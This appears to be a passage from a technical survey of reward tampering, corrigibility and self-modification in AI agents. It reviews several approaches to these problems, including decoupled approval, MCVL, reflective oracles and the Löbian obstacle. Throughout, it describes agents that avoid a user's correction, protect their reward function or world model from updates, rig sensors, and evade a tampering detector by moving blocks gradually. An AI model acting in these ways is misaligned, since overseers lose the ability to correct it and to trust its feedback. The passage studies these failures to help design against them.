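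A TI-considering agent anticipates the change, as the realistic agent in the chess example did. It predicts that if it passes the user, it will later gather the diamond and leave the rocks, an outcome its current reward function scores at −1 per step. Going around the user and gathering the rocks scores 2. The agent therefore leaves the switching squares alone, but it also avoids correction and gathers the wrong objects.

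A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function would guide all its future actions. It wrongly expects to gather the rocks whichever route it takes, so it has no reason to avoid the user, which leaves it open to correction. It takes the direct route, the user corrects the values, and the agent gathers the diamond.

Both results depend on assumptions like those behind Theorem 16. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions and must score states of the world, not its own later contents. For the TI-considering agent, it must also carry no information about how the world will develop, or the agent might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.

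Like the ignorant chess agent, the TI-ignoring agent has no reason to protect its reward function, so it would walk over a switching square on its direct route. It also fails to prepare for corrections, so it may spend a long time moving rocks that it will later have to remove. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

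### Learning the goal from feedback

An agent whose fixed goal is to do what the user wants can plan for a correction without trying to influence it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The cleaning robot that learned its owner's preferences from its history had this kind of goal. Evidence about what the user wants affects the agent's utility only through the agent's later decisions, so its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible.

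This agent never observes the true goal, so its designers must specify how the user's behaviour depends on that goal. If they get this wrong, the agent may treat a real correction as uninformative. The agent can also cause harm in seeking information, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

Another approach does not require specifying that relationship. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and maximises that function. If it has learned how the user makes updates, it can predict that the function would have rewarded diamonds. The actual update no longer changes what the agent maximises, which is a drawback if the user makes a correction that would not have happened under the safe policy.

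| Design | Switches its own reward values | Response to the user | Gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it receives | Yes | Avoids or undoes the correction | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, TI-considering | No | Avoids the correction | Rocks |
| Current function, TI-ignoring | No | Passes the user and accepts the correction | Diamonds |
| Direct learning | No | Seeks out the user | Diamonds |
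| Function that a safe policy would have produced | No | Predicts the correction | Diamonds |

Designers can combine these ideas by making a learning agent ignore the effects of future changes to its learning process. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from switching to a simpler process if the learning goes wrong.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to an ordinary reward signal, which the agent treats as evidence about the true utility function. Without a further constraint, this does not prevent tampering. Suppose a chess agent considers two utility functions possible, *u*₁ with probability 2/3 and *u*₂ with probability 1/3. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but *u*₁ assigns −1 to a lost game and *u*₂ assigns 1. The agent can rig its sensor to always report a reward of 1.

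If the agent loses with a rigged sensor, it observes a reward of 1. Only *u*₂ gives 1 for a loss, so the agent becomes certain of *u*₂ and values the loss at 1. It values a neutral position at 0, so it prefers to rig its sensor and lose. In general, this agent values every action exactly as a reward-maximiser does.

The remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For each state *s* that could follow an action, the agent makes two predictions:

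- B(*r* | *s*), the probability that it will observe reward *r*
- C(*r* | *s*), the probability that the true utility of *s* is *r*

The agent may take the action only if B and C assign the same probability to every reward in every state that could follow. For a loss with a rigged sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, but C assigns it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

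The rule works for the same reason that honest evidence can't be expected to raise a belief. When B and C agree, the agent expects its belief in each utility function to be the same after the reward as before. The value of an action then simplifies to

V(*a*) = Σ_*s* Σ_*u* B(*s* | *a*) C(*u*) *u*(*s*)

The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it, although it still learns from the rewards it actually receives.

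Designers need B and C to agree whenever the sensor works properly, but they don't have to list the actions that count as tampering. They can do this by finding a few states where the sensor certainly works and deriving C from B there. Two such states were enough in a small simulation with ten possible utility functions and seven possible rewards. The reward-maximising agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. The constrained agent took only permitted actions, and under most settings all of these left the sensor intact.

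The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and nobody has shown how closely B and C must agree in practice. The rule also permits some harmless tampering. In the neutral position, where both functions give 0, the agent could fix its sensor at 0, but it would gain nothing. More seriously, some possible utility functions may themselves assign higher utility to a rigged sensor.

### Rewards based on histories or beliefs

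An agent that plans with its current reward function can still feed that function false information, as the chess agent did with its second bug. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each time it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. After four visits, it sees diamonds everywhere and can earn reward just by looking at the goal area.

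A reward function based on the agent's whole history can account for those four visits. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions would reliably do the task. The function rewards the agent for as long as its history matches that rule. In this grid, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops. But a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly, so a useful function would need to reward success however the agent achieved it. It would also need separate protection, because a reward function can't penalise an agent that has already replaced it.

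Hibbard proposes computing the reward from the agent's beliefs instead. In the grid, the agent's view is accurate at first, and adding a fifth fake diamond clears all the fakes. To predict what it will see after the fakes are cleared, the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds. A reward function that uses this part of the agent's beliefs can ignore the fake ones.

This makes the reward depend on how the agent stores its beliefs. One world model might store 90% confidence that a floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models and kept its old reward function, it would start to prefer dirty floors. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its world model, even against training that would improve it. A TI-ignoring agent scores the beliefs that its present model would form, so it has no reason to replace the model or to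 resist an update.

An agent that combines belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring planning has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or its inputs, provided that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and those beliefs track progress on the task. The second condition may not hold, because training a model to predict observations does not encourage it to represent dirt that no future observation could reveal.

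### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers only the most plausible world models when it plans, adding them in order of probability, highest first, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan whose worst outcome among those models is best.

Pessimism could discourage tampering when an agent considers both a "distal" model, in which reward comes from the number on the box, and a "proximal" model, in which it comes from whatever the camera records. Suppose honest work is worth 0.6 per step under both models, while covering the camera is worth 1 under the proximal model and 0.1 under the distal one. The pessimistic agent assigns covering the camera the lower of its two values, 0.1, so it keeps working and doesn't test which model is right. This works only if the distal model is probable enough for the agent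 to consider it. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as informal and say it needs more rigour.

They do prove a general result about any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. One of the agent's models matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation made before E can refute this model. If β is high enough for the agent to include it, any plan that causes E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will then choose something else or, if every option is worth zero, hand the decision to a mentor, such as a human.

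The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / *w*_E

where *w*_E is the model's initial weight. If *w*_E is one in a million, this formula guarantees a risk of at most 1% only when β is at least 0.99999999. The designers don't need to know what E is or how to describe it, but the agent's models must be able to represent it.

The mentor also helps the agent learn, because pessimism discourages exploration. The agent is more likely to defer when it thinks the mentor could earn much more reward than its own cautious plan would. Over time, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls towards zero. But the theorem doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so a mentor who tampered with the camera could set a precedent for the agent. The agent also avoids beneficial events that have never happened before, and the calculations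 are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

### Separating feedback from the action it judges

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for learners that don't plan with a world model. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest expected approval at each step.

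At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, then uses the answer to update only its tendency to take the action it asked about.

Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for cleaning and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to any feedback arriving at that step. An ordinary learner receives 1 when it cleans and 10 when it presses the button, so it learns to press. If a decoupled learner presses the button with probability *p*, its average feedback is

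1 + 10*p* when it asks about cleaning

0 + 10*p* when it asks about pressing the button

Cleaning is always ahead by 1, because pressing the button raises both scores equally.

Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy-gradient learning, the average update is the same as it would be without tampering. For Q-learning, the differences between the learned values approach the true differences in approval. The Q-learning version needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without it, the agent can learn to tamper even though its feedback comes from the same source. Designers therefore need to know the update rule as well as the reward to predict what a learner will pursue.

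The proofs assume that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. An agent that persuaded its supervisor to approve of button-pressing would violate this assumption. The supervisor also has to understand the environment well enough to judge each action's long-term effects.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a platform for testing such methods in simulated 3D worlds where all feedback passes through physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can corrupt it by pushing a block. Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

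| Learning method | Feedback on the action taken | Decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 18% of episodes with tampering, average return 13.4 | 6%, 13.7 |
| Q-learning | 26%, 9.5 | 12%, 11.9 |

An agent trained on ordinary reward that passed through the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes. Another agent, whose reward did not pass through the blocks, still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so a 6% rate isn't evidence of an incentive to tamper.

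Penalising tampering was much less effective. The researchers trained a detector that ended the episode in 98% of cases when tested on an agent it had not been trained on. But an agent trained with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

These experiments support the theory, but under favourable conditions, because the approval came from a neural network trained with access to the true reward rather than from people. Each result is also the average of only two training runs.

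### Screening new experience by present values

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) apply the idea of judging changes by the agent's current values to standard deep reinforcement learning. Their agent learns from transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. A transition with a false reward can change what the agent values, so the method (MCVL) treats each new transition as a proposed change to the agent.

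The agent first learns from seed data that contains no tampering. It builds a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward to follow. When a new transition arrives, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It compares the reward with its prediction and accepts the transition if the two are close.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps. One learns from the existing data, and the other also learns from the new transition.
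3. It runs both copies from the same starting states in a model of the environment, and scores their behaviour with its present reward model and value function.
4. It keeps the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of *n* steps is

R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γR(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(*s*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

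where R is the reward model and Q is the value function. Neither changes during the comparison, so a copy that has learned to value tampering can't use its new values to raise its own score.

In their version of Rocks and Diamonds, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and a rock earns −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. After using the switch, the agent observes a reward of 10 where its model predicts −1. The copy that learns from this transition starts pushing rocks into the goal area. The current reward model still scores rocks at −1, so this copy scores lower in the comparison and the agent discards the transition.

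If the agent's scores are always within ε of the return its designers would assign, the method is guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and to accept any that would raise it by more than 2ε. With ε = 0.5, the agent could accept a loss of up to 1. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, so many small losses could in principle add up. It also assumes that the agent's current values are close to what the designers intend.

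Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in seven environments, four of them gridworlds and three of them simulated robots:

| Environment | Intended task | Source of misleading reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell pays 5, but using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Crossing costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
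| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Gather diamonds | A switch makes rocks appear valuable |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in a certain small region for 15 frames pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays a bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Running fast with the front end low pays a bonus |

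For the gridworlds, the seed data came from copies of the environments that lacked the misleading reward. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonus.

Over ten runs in each environment, MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward, while the standard learners pursued the misleading reward. The robots also did much better with MCVL than with a policy that stopped learning after the seed data, so MCVL let them keep improving after that point.

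A simpler method did almost as well as MCVL. The researchers froze the reward model after training it on the seed data and let the agent learn from its predictions, without screening any transitions. This matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments, where much of the protection seems to come from starting with a good reward model. In Absent Supervisor, however, the frozen model was inaccurate, and nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. MCVL did not fail in this way. The comparison in Tomato Watering isn't fair, because MCVL also had a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort.

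Opryshko and colleagues also examined the common approach of penalising an agent for straying from a trusted policy. They checked whether any strength of penalty would favour the intended behaviour over both tampering and staying with the trusted policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength worked in any of the ten runs. In Box Moving, some strength worked in at most six runs, depending on how they defined the policies and the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent tampering often also prevented useful improvement.

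The check was unreliable when the agent looked only one training step ahead. One step barely changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the agent's values have already shifted to favour tampering. In most of the gridworlds, each copy therefore trained for 5,000 steps or more. On the robot tasks, MCVL took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long to train as the standard learner.

Discarding rejected transitions worked better than replacing their rewards with a large penalty. The penalties taught the copies to avoid tampering too, so later comparisons were less likely to reveal which transitions would encourage it. MCVL needed only a little seed data. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe copy were enough for all ten runs, but with no such steps, MCVL did no better than the standard learner.

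The method became less reliable as the environment differed more from the seed data. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only what the agent saw, yet the method detected harmful transitions less consistently. Removing two walls to open a new route had a similar effect. In Tomato Watering, the method worked only because the researchers supplied a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes. An agent whose sensors give it false readings would have to learn such a model. In Box Moving, the method worked as well with a learned model as with the real environment.

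MCVL also can't correct a mistake that is already part of the agent's values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model already gives high reward for collecting boosts, the comparison will favour this behaviour. Like the realistic agent, an agent that uses MCVL could reject a legitimate correction. If it had learned from the seed data to gather rocks and its user then began to reward diamonds, it would discard the evidence that its values were wrong.

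## Predicting and trusting a modified version of itself

MCVL evaluates a change by training a copy of the agent and observing what the copy does. This is practical when the copy is no harder to run than the original. It is harder for a cleaning robot that could install a faster processor or rewrite its planner, because the robot has to predict the behaviour of a machine at least as complicated as itself. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues on harmless self-modification assumes that the agent can make this prediction.

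Predicting one's own behaviour can also make the prediction false. If the robot's program predicts which way the robot will turn at the next corner and then makes it turn the other way, every definite prediction will be wrong. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it predicts only its observations and rewards, and treats its future actions as free choices. For the same reason, it can't predict that something will change how it chooses its actions.

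### Predicting actions and percepts together

Hutter suggested an alternative in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which is to treat the agent's actions as random variables and predict them along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse an agent of this kind, which they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that generate the whole sequence of actions and percepts. After history *h*, the probability that action *a* will bring percept *e* is

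ξ(*e* | *ha*) = ξ(*hae*) / ξ(*ha*)

where ξ is the average of the probabilities that these programs assign to a sequence, weighted towards simple programs.

The robot now treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it gives equal weight to two programs. In one it starts the brush 90% of the time, and in the other 30%. When it considers starting the brush, the weight of the first program rises from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, before any percept arrives. Ordinary AIXI would change the weights only after seeing the result.

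Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on an environment that simply copies the agent's action. If the agent sends 1, it receives 1, and if it sends 0, it receives 0. They prove that there is an infinite sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … for which

ξ(*a*₁ | *a*₁) × ξ(*a*₂ | *a*₁*a*₁*a*₂) × … × ξ(*a*ₜ | *a*₁*a*₁…*a*ₜ) → 0

Each factor is the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept. If the agent were learning the rule properly, the factors would approach 1 so quickly that their product would stay above zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail in this way because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a thousand, AIXI always assigns the correct sequence of percepts a probability of at least one in a thousand.

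The proof uses the least helpful actions possible, which no program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's actions do not come from any of its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about those actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions.

Normalising joint AIXI's predictions partly repairs them. The probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. If the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, with 0.39 missing, normalisation raises the correct one to 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalisation, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. So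 in the copying environment, joint AIXI doesn't keep expecting the wrong percept. Its error lies in the missing probability, which Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret as the chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is too complex to be one of its own hypotheses. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, remove this problem. In computability theory, an oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Will this program output *x* with a probability above *p*?", and the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

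This last rule resolves the contradiction at the corner. The robot asks the oracle whether it will turn left with probability above 1/2, then turns right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, and the robot turns left half the time. The probability of turning left is exactly 1/2, so the rule allows either answer.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, use such oracles to build a set of policies that contains every computable policy, as well as optimal policies for agents whose beliefs cover that set. An agent can therefore give its own policy a probability above zero. Its beliefs then contain what researchers call a grain of truth, which by standard results guarantees that its predictions become accurate along the history it actually experiences. The oracle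 also assigns the probability left over when programs never finish.

However, no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, but it can't determine how close each guess is. This is still better than what researchers have shown for AIXI, which may not be limit-computable unless one accepts approximately optimal actions. Wyeth and Hutter's main reservation is that an agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power. Such an agent would have no use for a faster processor, for example, so it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement.

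### Agents that distrust their future choices

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaces most of AIXI's planning with self-prediction. It keeps one belief ξ about the environment and another belief ζ about its own policy, and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Q(*h*, *a*; ξ, ζ)

This is the total reward the agent expects if it takes *a* now and ζ correctly describes all its later actions. The agent optimises only the current step.

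Catt and colleagues reported a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in it. The proof requires the agent's policy to be among those the agent considers possible. Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies for which this holds, though reflective oracles provide one. The proof also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition that nobody had shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

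Wyeth (2025) uses a swimming example in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* to show how this condition can fail. An agent that swims well is on one island and would like to reach another. Suppose that staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim, but Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it thinks it is only 40% likely to choose to swim rather than sink, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays where it is. Because it stays, it doesn't see itself swim and so doesn't correct the prediction.

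Random exploration can solve this problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show without the off-policy condition that Self-AIXI with occasional random actions eventually performs close to optimally if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. But this kind of guarantee compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position, so it still holds if a random action drowns the agent, because no policy could do better from then on.

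Sometimes an agent is right to distrust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, a robot cleans a nuclear site where the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it doesn't follow its plans there. The uncertainty that keeps the swimmer on its island therefore also protects the robot from the radiation.

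Wyeth tried to prove that an agent that uses a reflective oracle to predict its actions and percepts jointly will act almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing well. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Beliefs about universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about itself and its environment separately, so it can't learn about its environment from its own behaviour. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues, whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, can use what they learn about themselves to learn about their environment, and vice versa. This is useful when the universe contains similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact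 copy of itself can take its own decision as evidence of the copy's decision, and so has a reason to cooperate. The same reasoning should help an agent predict a modified successor, since the successor is also similar to it.

Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles to define predictors called reflective universal inductors. These give some weight to every computable universe and satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, so agents that use them can predict one another consistently. They give more weight to simpler universes. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent expects some similarity between agents from the start.

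No ordinary program can be a predictor of this kind. If one could, some computable universe could run the program and always produce the outcome the program rated less probable, so the program would never learn to predict that universe. Reflective universal inductors therefore make the agent's beliefs consistent but not computable.

It is less clear how much the joint beliefs add. Wyeth shows that when reflective oracles are available, joint and separate beliefs assign any history the same probability up to a constant factor. If the factor is 2^20, switching from one to the other reduces the agent's total lifetime surprise by at most 20 bits. With enough experience, Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its environment are connected. The difference could still matter in a single game against a copy, where the agent has no time to learn.

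### An agent made only of data

Orseau and Ring go further and remove the separate rule that picks the agent's actions. In their model of space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is data in the environment, and the environment runs it along with everything else. If πₜ is the agent's content at step *t*, its value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ *u*(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into πₜ, *u* is the utility and γₜ is the weight of step *t*. The formula contains no actions, and the only choice is the initial program π₁, which the designers pick from all programs up to a certain length. After that, the environment may extend, move or delete it.

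Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. An agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may fly in and destroy the heart. The best initial program is the one whose heart is likely to last longest. That program might detect and avoid gliders, but it need not represent the goal.

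In this model, an agent can predict that people will replace its code with something more efficient. Orseau and Ring say that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine could predict this even in principle. Their model avoids the difficulty of self-prediction by giving every possible initial program a value and selecting the program with the highest, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent choosing its next version faces the same difficulty its designers did. It has to convince itself that the next version will behave well, even though that version may reason exactly as the current one does.

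### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Fallenstein and Soares study a similar agent with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, which doesn't have to be trustworthy, proposes an action along with a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. The verifier checks the proof in a formal theory T, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise. As long as everything T proves is true, the agent can't expect to do worse than the default.

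Now suppose the proposed action is to install a successor that works in the same way and uses the same theory. Let φ(*a*) mean "action *a* is at least as good as the successor's default", and let □φ(*a*) mean "T proves φ(*a*)". The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. According to the successor's code, it takes an action *a* other than its default only if □φ(*a*).
2. Whatever T proves is true, so □φ(*a*) → φ(*a*).
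3. The successor therefore never does worse than its default.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the code. The second step is the problem, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. If T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T already proves φ.

To prove this, suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

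If T contained the second step for every action, it would prove that every action is at least as good as the default, including driving down the stairs. A trustworthy theory therefore can't contain that step for every action, so the agent can't use this argument to justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

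Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine meets the obstacle twice. First, it can't prove that a successor with the same theory is trustworthy. Second, it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove that any change is worthwhile, so even without the rewrite it might adopt the best possible policy by luck.

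Adding the missing trust as an axiom makes things worse, because the agent can then put off its goal forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. In their example, an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will be pressed later. The next version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent without the axiom can't complete this argument, so it presses the button now.

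They admit that real agents will not reason about the physical world by formal proof, but they consider proof a natural tool for checking a successor's code. The procrastination argument depends only on an agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning. A system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the obstacle had almost the same flaw.

### Ways round the obstacle

One approach uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the axiom that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. This justifies seven rewrites, each to a weaker theory, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot justify another in this way.

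Fallenstein found a more promising sequence in which every theory trusts the next one, so the rewrites never have to stop. The trust covers only statements of the form "for every *n*, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. "The robot never breaks a window" qualifies if a program can check what happens up to any given step, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't, because it can't be disproved by waiting any finite time.

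Comparisons of discounted utility can take the required form. With a discount factor of 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, all the steps after the first 50 add at most 0.9^50/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.05, to the total. An agent can therefore replace a claim about an infinite future with a series of claims about finite stretches of it, each with a margin for later utility. Fallenstein and Soares call these partial solutions and leave a fully satisfying one as an open problem.

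Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* proposes to avoid the obstacle by doing without infinite sets. Current physics suggests that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, so it has a finite number of possible states, histories and agent programs. A theory about finitely many things can be consistent, complete and decidable. This removes the logical barrier, but a universe of that size has up to 2^(10^120) states, too many for any machine inside it to check one by one. Hibbard thinks that inaccurate models and limited memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than the logical ones.

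### Learning the value of an upgrade from experience

An agent with limited resources can't work out what it would compute with greater resources, and the world won't wait while it tries. Hibbard therefore designs a self-modelling agent that learns from its own record how much utility tends to follow each kind of action. At step *t*, it gives the action it took at an earlier step *i* the value

( *u*ᵢ + γ*u*ᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(*t*−*i*) *u*ₜ ) / ( 1 − γ^(*t*−*i*+1) )

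The numerator adds up the discounted utility since the action. Dividing by the denominator scales that sum up to what it would be if the future continued in the same way. Suppose the robot installed more memory three steps ago and has since had utilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With γ = 0.9, the sum is 0.5 + 0.54 + 0.567 = 1.607, and dividing by 0.271 gives about 5.9.

The agent adds these values to its history and looks for the simple program that best explains the whole record. It then picks the action for which this program predicts the highest value. It doesn't simulate its future self or assume that it will keep its present form. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength depends in a fairly regular way on how many moves ahead they search, so one can estimate an improved program's strength before building it.

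Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, also predicts its future reward directly from experience, without modelling the environment. They prove that it becomes nearly optimal if its predictions contain a grain of truth and it keeps exploring, but its design stays fixed. Hibbard's agent can change, but he gives no such guarantee. His agent also bases its early estimates on little evidence. After one step with a utility of 0.7, the formula gives the action a value of 7, so a change that helps at first and does damage later will look good until the damage appears.

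### When improvement destroys the ability to learn

Wang and colleagues' results on self-modifying learners concern this kind of mistake. An agent with a fixed architecture chooses from a fixed family of models, and designers can work out how much data it needs. Once the agent can change its architecture, the capacity limit in their theorem has to cover every model that any future version might use.

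Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. Suppose each version of the robot uses a single fixed rule for telling clean floors from dirty ones. Each version then has zero capacity, because a single rule can't fit different labellings of the same examples. But if the robot can install any rule, the versions together can fit any labels, so their combined capacity has no limit.

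Wang and colleagues consider five kinds of modification:

| What changes | Example | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | A new learning rate | Can't restore the guarantee if capacity is infinite |
| Representation | A polynomial of higher degree | Can add capacity without limit |
| Architecture | More layers, or a separate planner | Matters through the models it makes available |
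| Hardware and memory | A different processor | None between equivalent general-purpose computers, but a fixed memory limit can prevent learning |
| Rule for accepting changes | A stricter test | Can keep capacity within bounds |

The memory limit matters even for very simple tasks. A robot might have to learn the weight above which an object is too heavy to push. If its memory has only 256 possible states, it can't distinguish more than 256 thresholds, however many examples it sees.

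Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn through changes that each raise its utility. They assume that the agent can always find a change that adds capacity without fitting its data any worse, and that its utility function rewards capacity for its own sake, as might happen if designers gave the robot credit for versatility. Every such change then raises its utility, so capacity grows forever. The proof does not cover an agent that values only a good fit. On a fixed set of examples, such an agent has no reason to add capacity once the fit is perfect, although by then it may already have too much capacity for the data.

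Their safeguard combines a validation test with a capacity cap, and the test's margin has to allow for measurement error. Suppose the error measured on the validation data is always within 0.03 of the true error, and the designers want each change to reduce the true error by at least 0.02. A change must then reduce the measured error by 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, because the old and new measurements could each be off by 0.03 in the direction that exaggerates the improvement. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best possible is 0.10, the robot can accept at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02 = 10 changes.

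The cap protects a worst-case guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than such guarantees suggest, so an agent that exceeds the cap can no longer rely on the theorem but will not necessarily fail.

The safeguard also works only while it stays in place. An agent that gains utility from forbidden changes has a reason to weaken the test that forbids them. Wang and colleagues say the test must be unalterable, enforced from outside, or changeable only in ways that provably keep the same cap. They do not claim to have solved how to protect whatever enforces this.

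## What an agent inside the world cannot know or control

More memory or a faster processor would remove only some of the limits on what an agent can know about itself. Even with unlimited computing power, a cleaning robot could not, for logical reasons, correctly answer every question about its own answers or bring about every outcome that depends on its own choices. Other limits exist because the robot is smaller than the world it is part of.

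### A question that every device gets wrong

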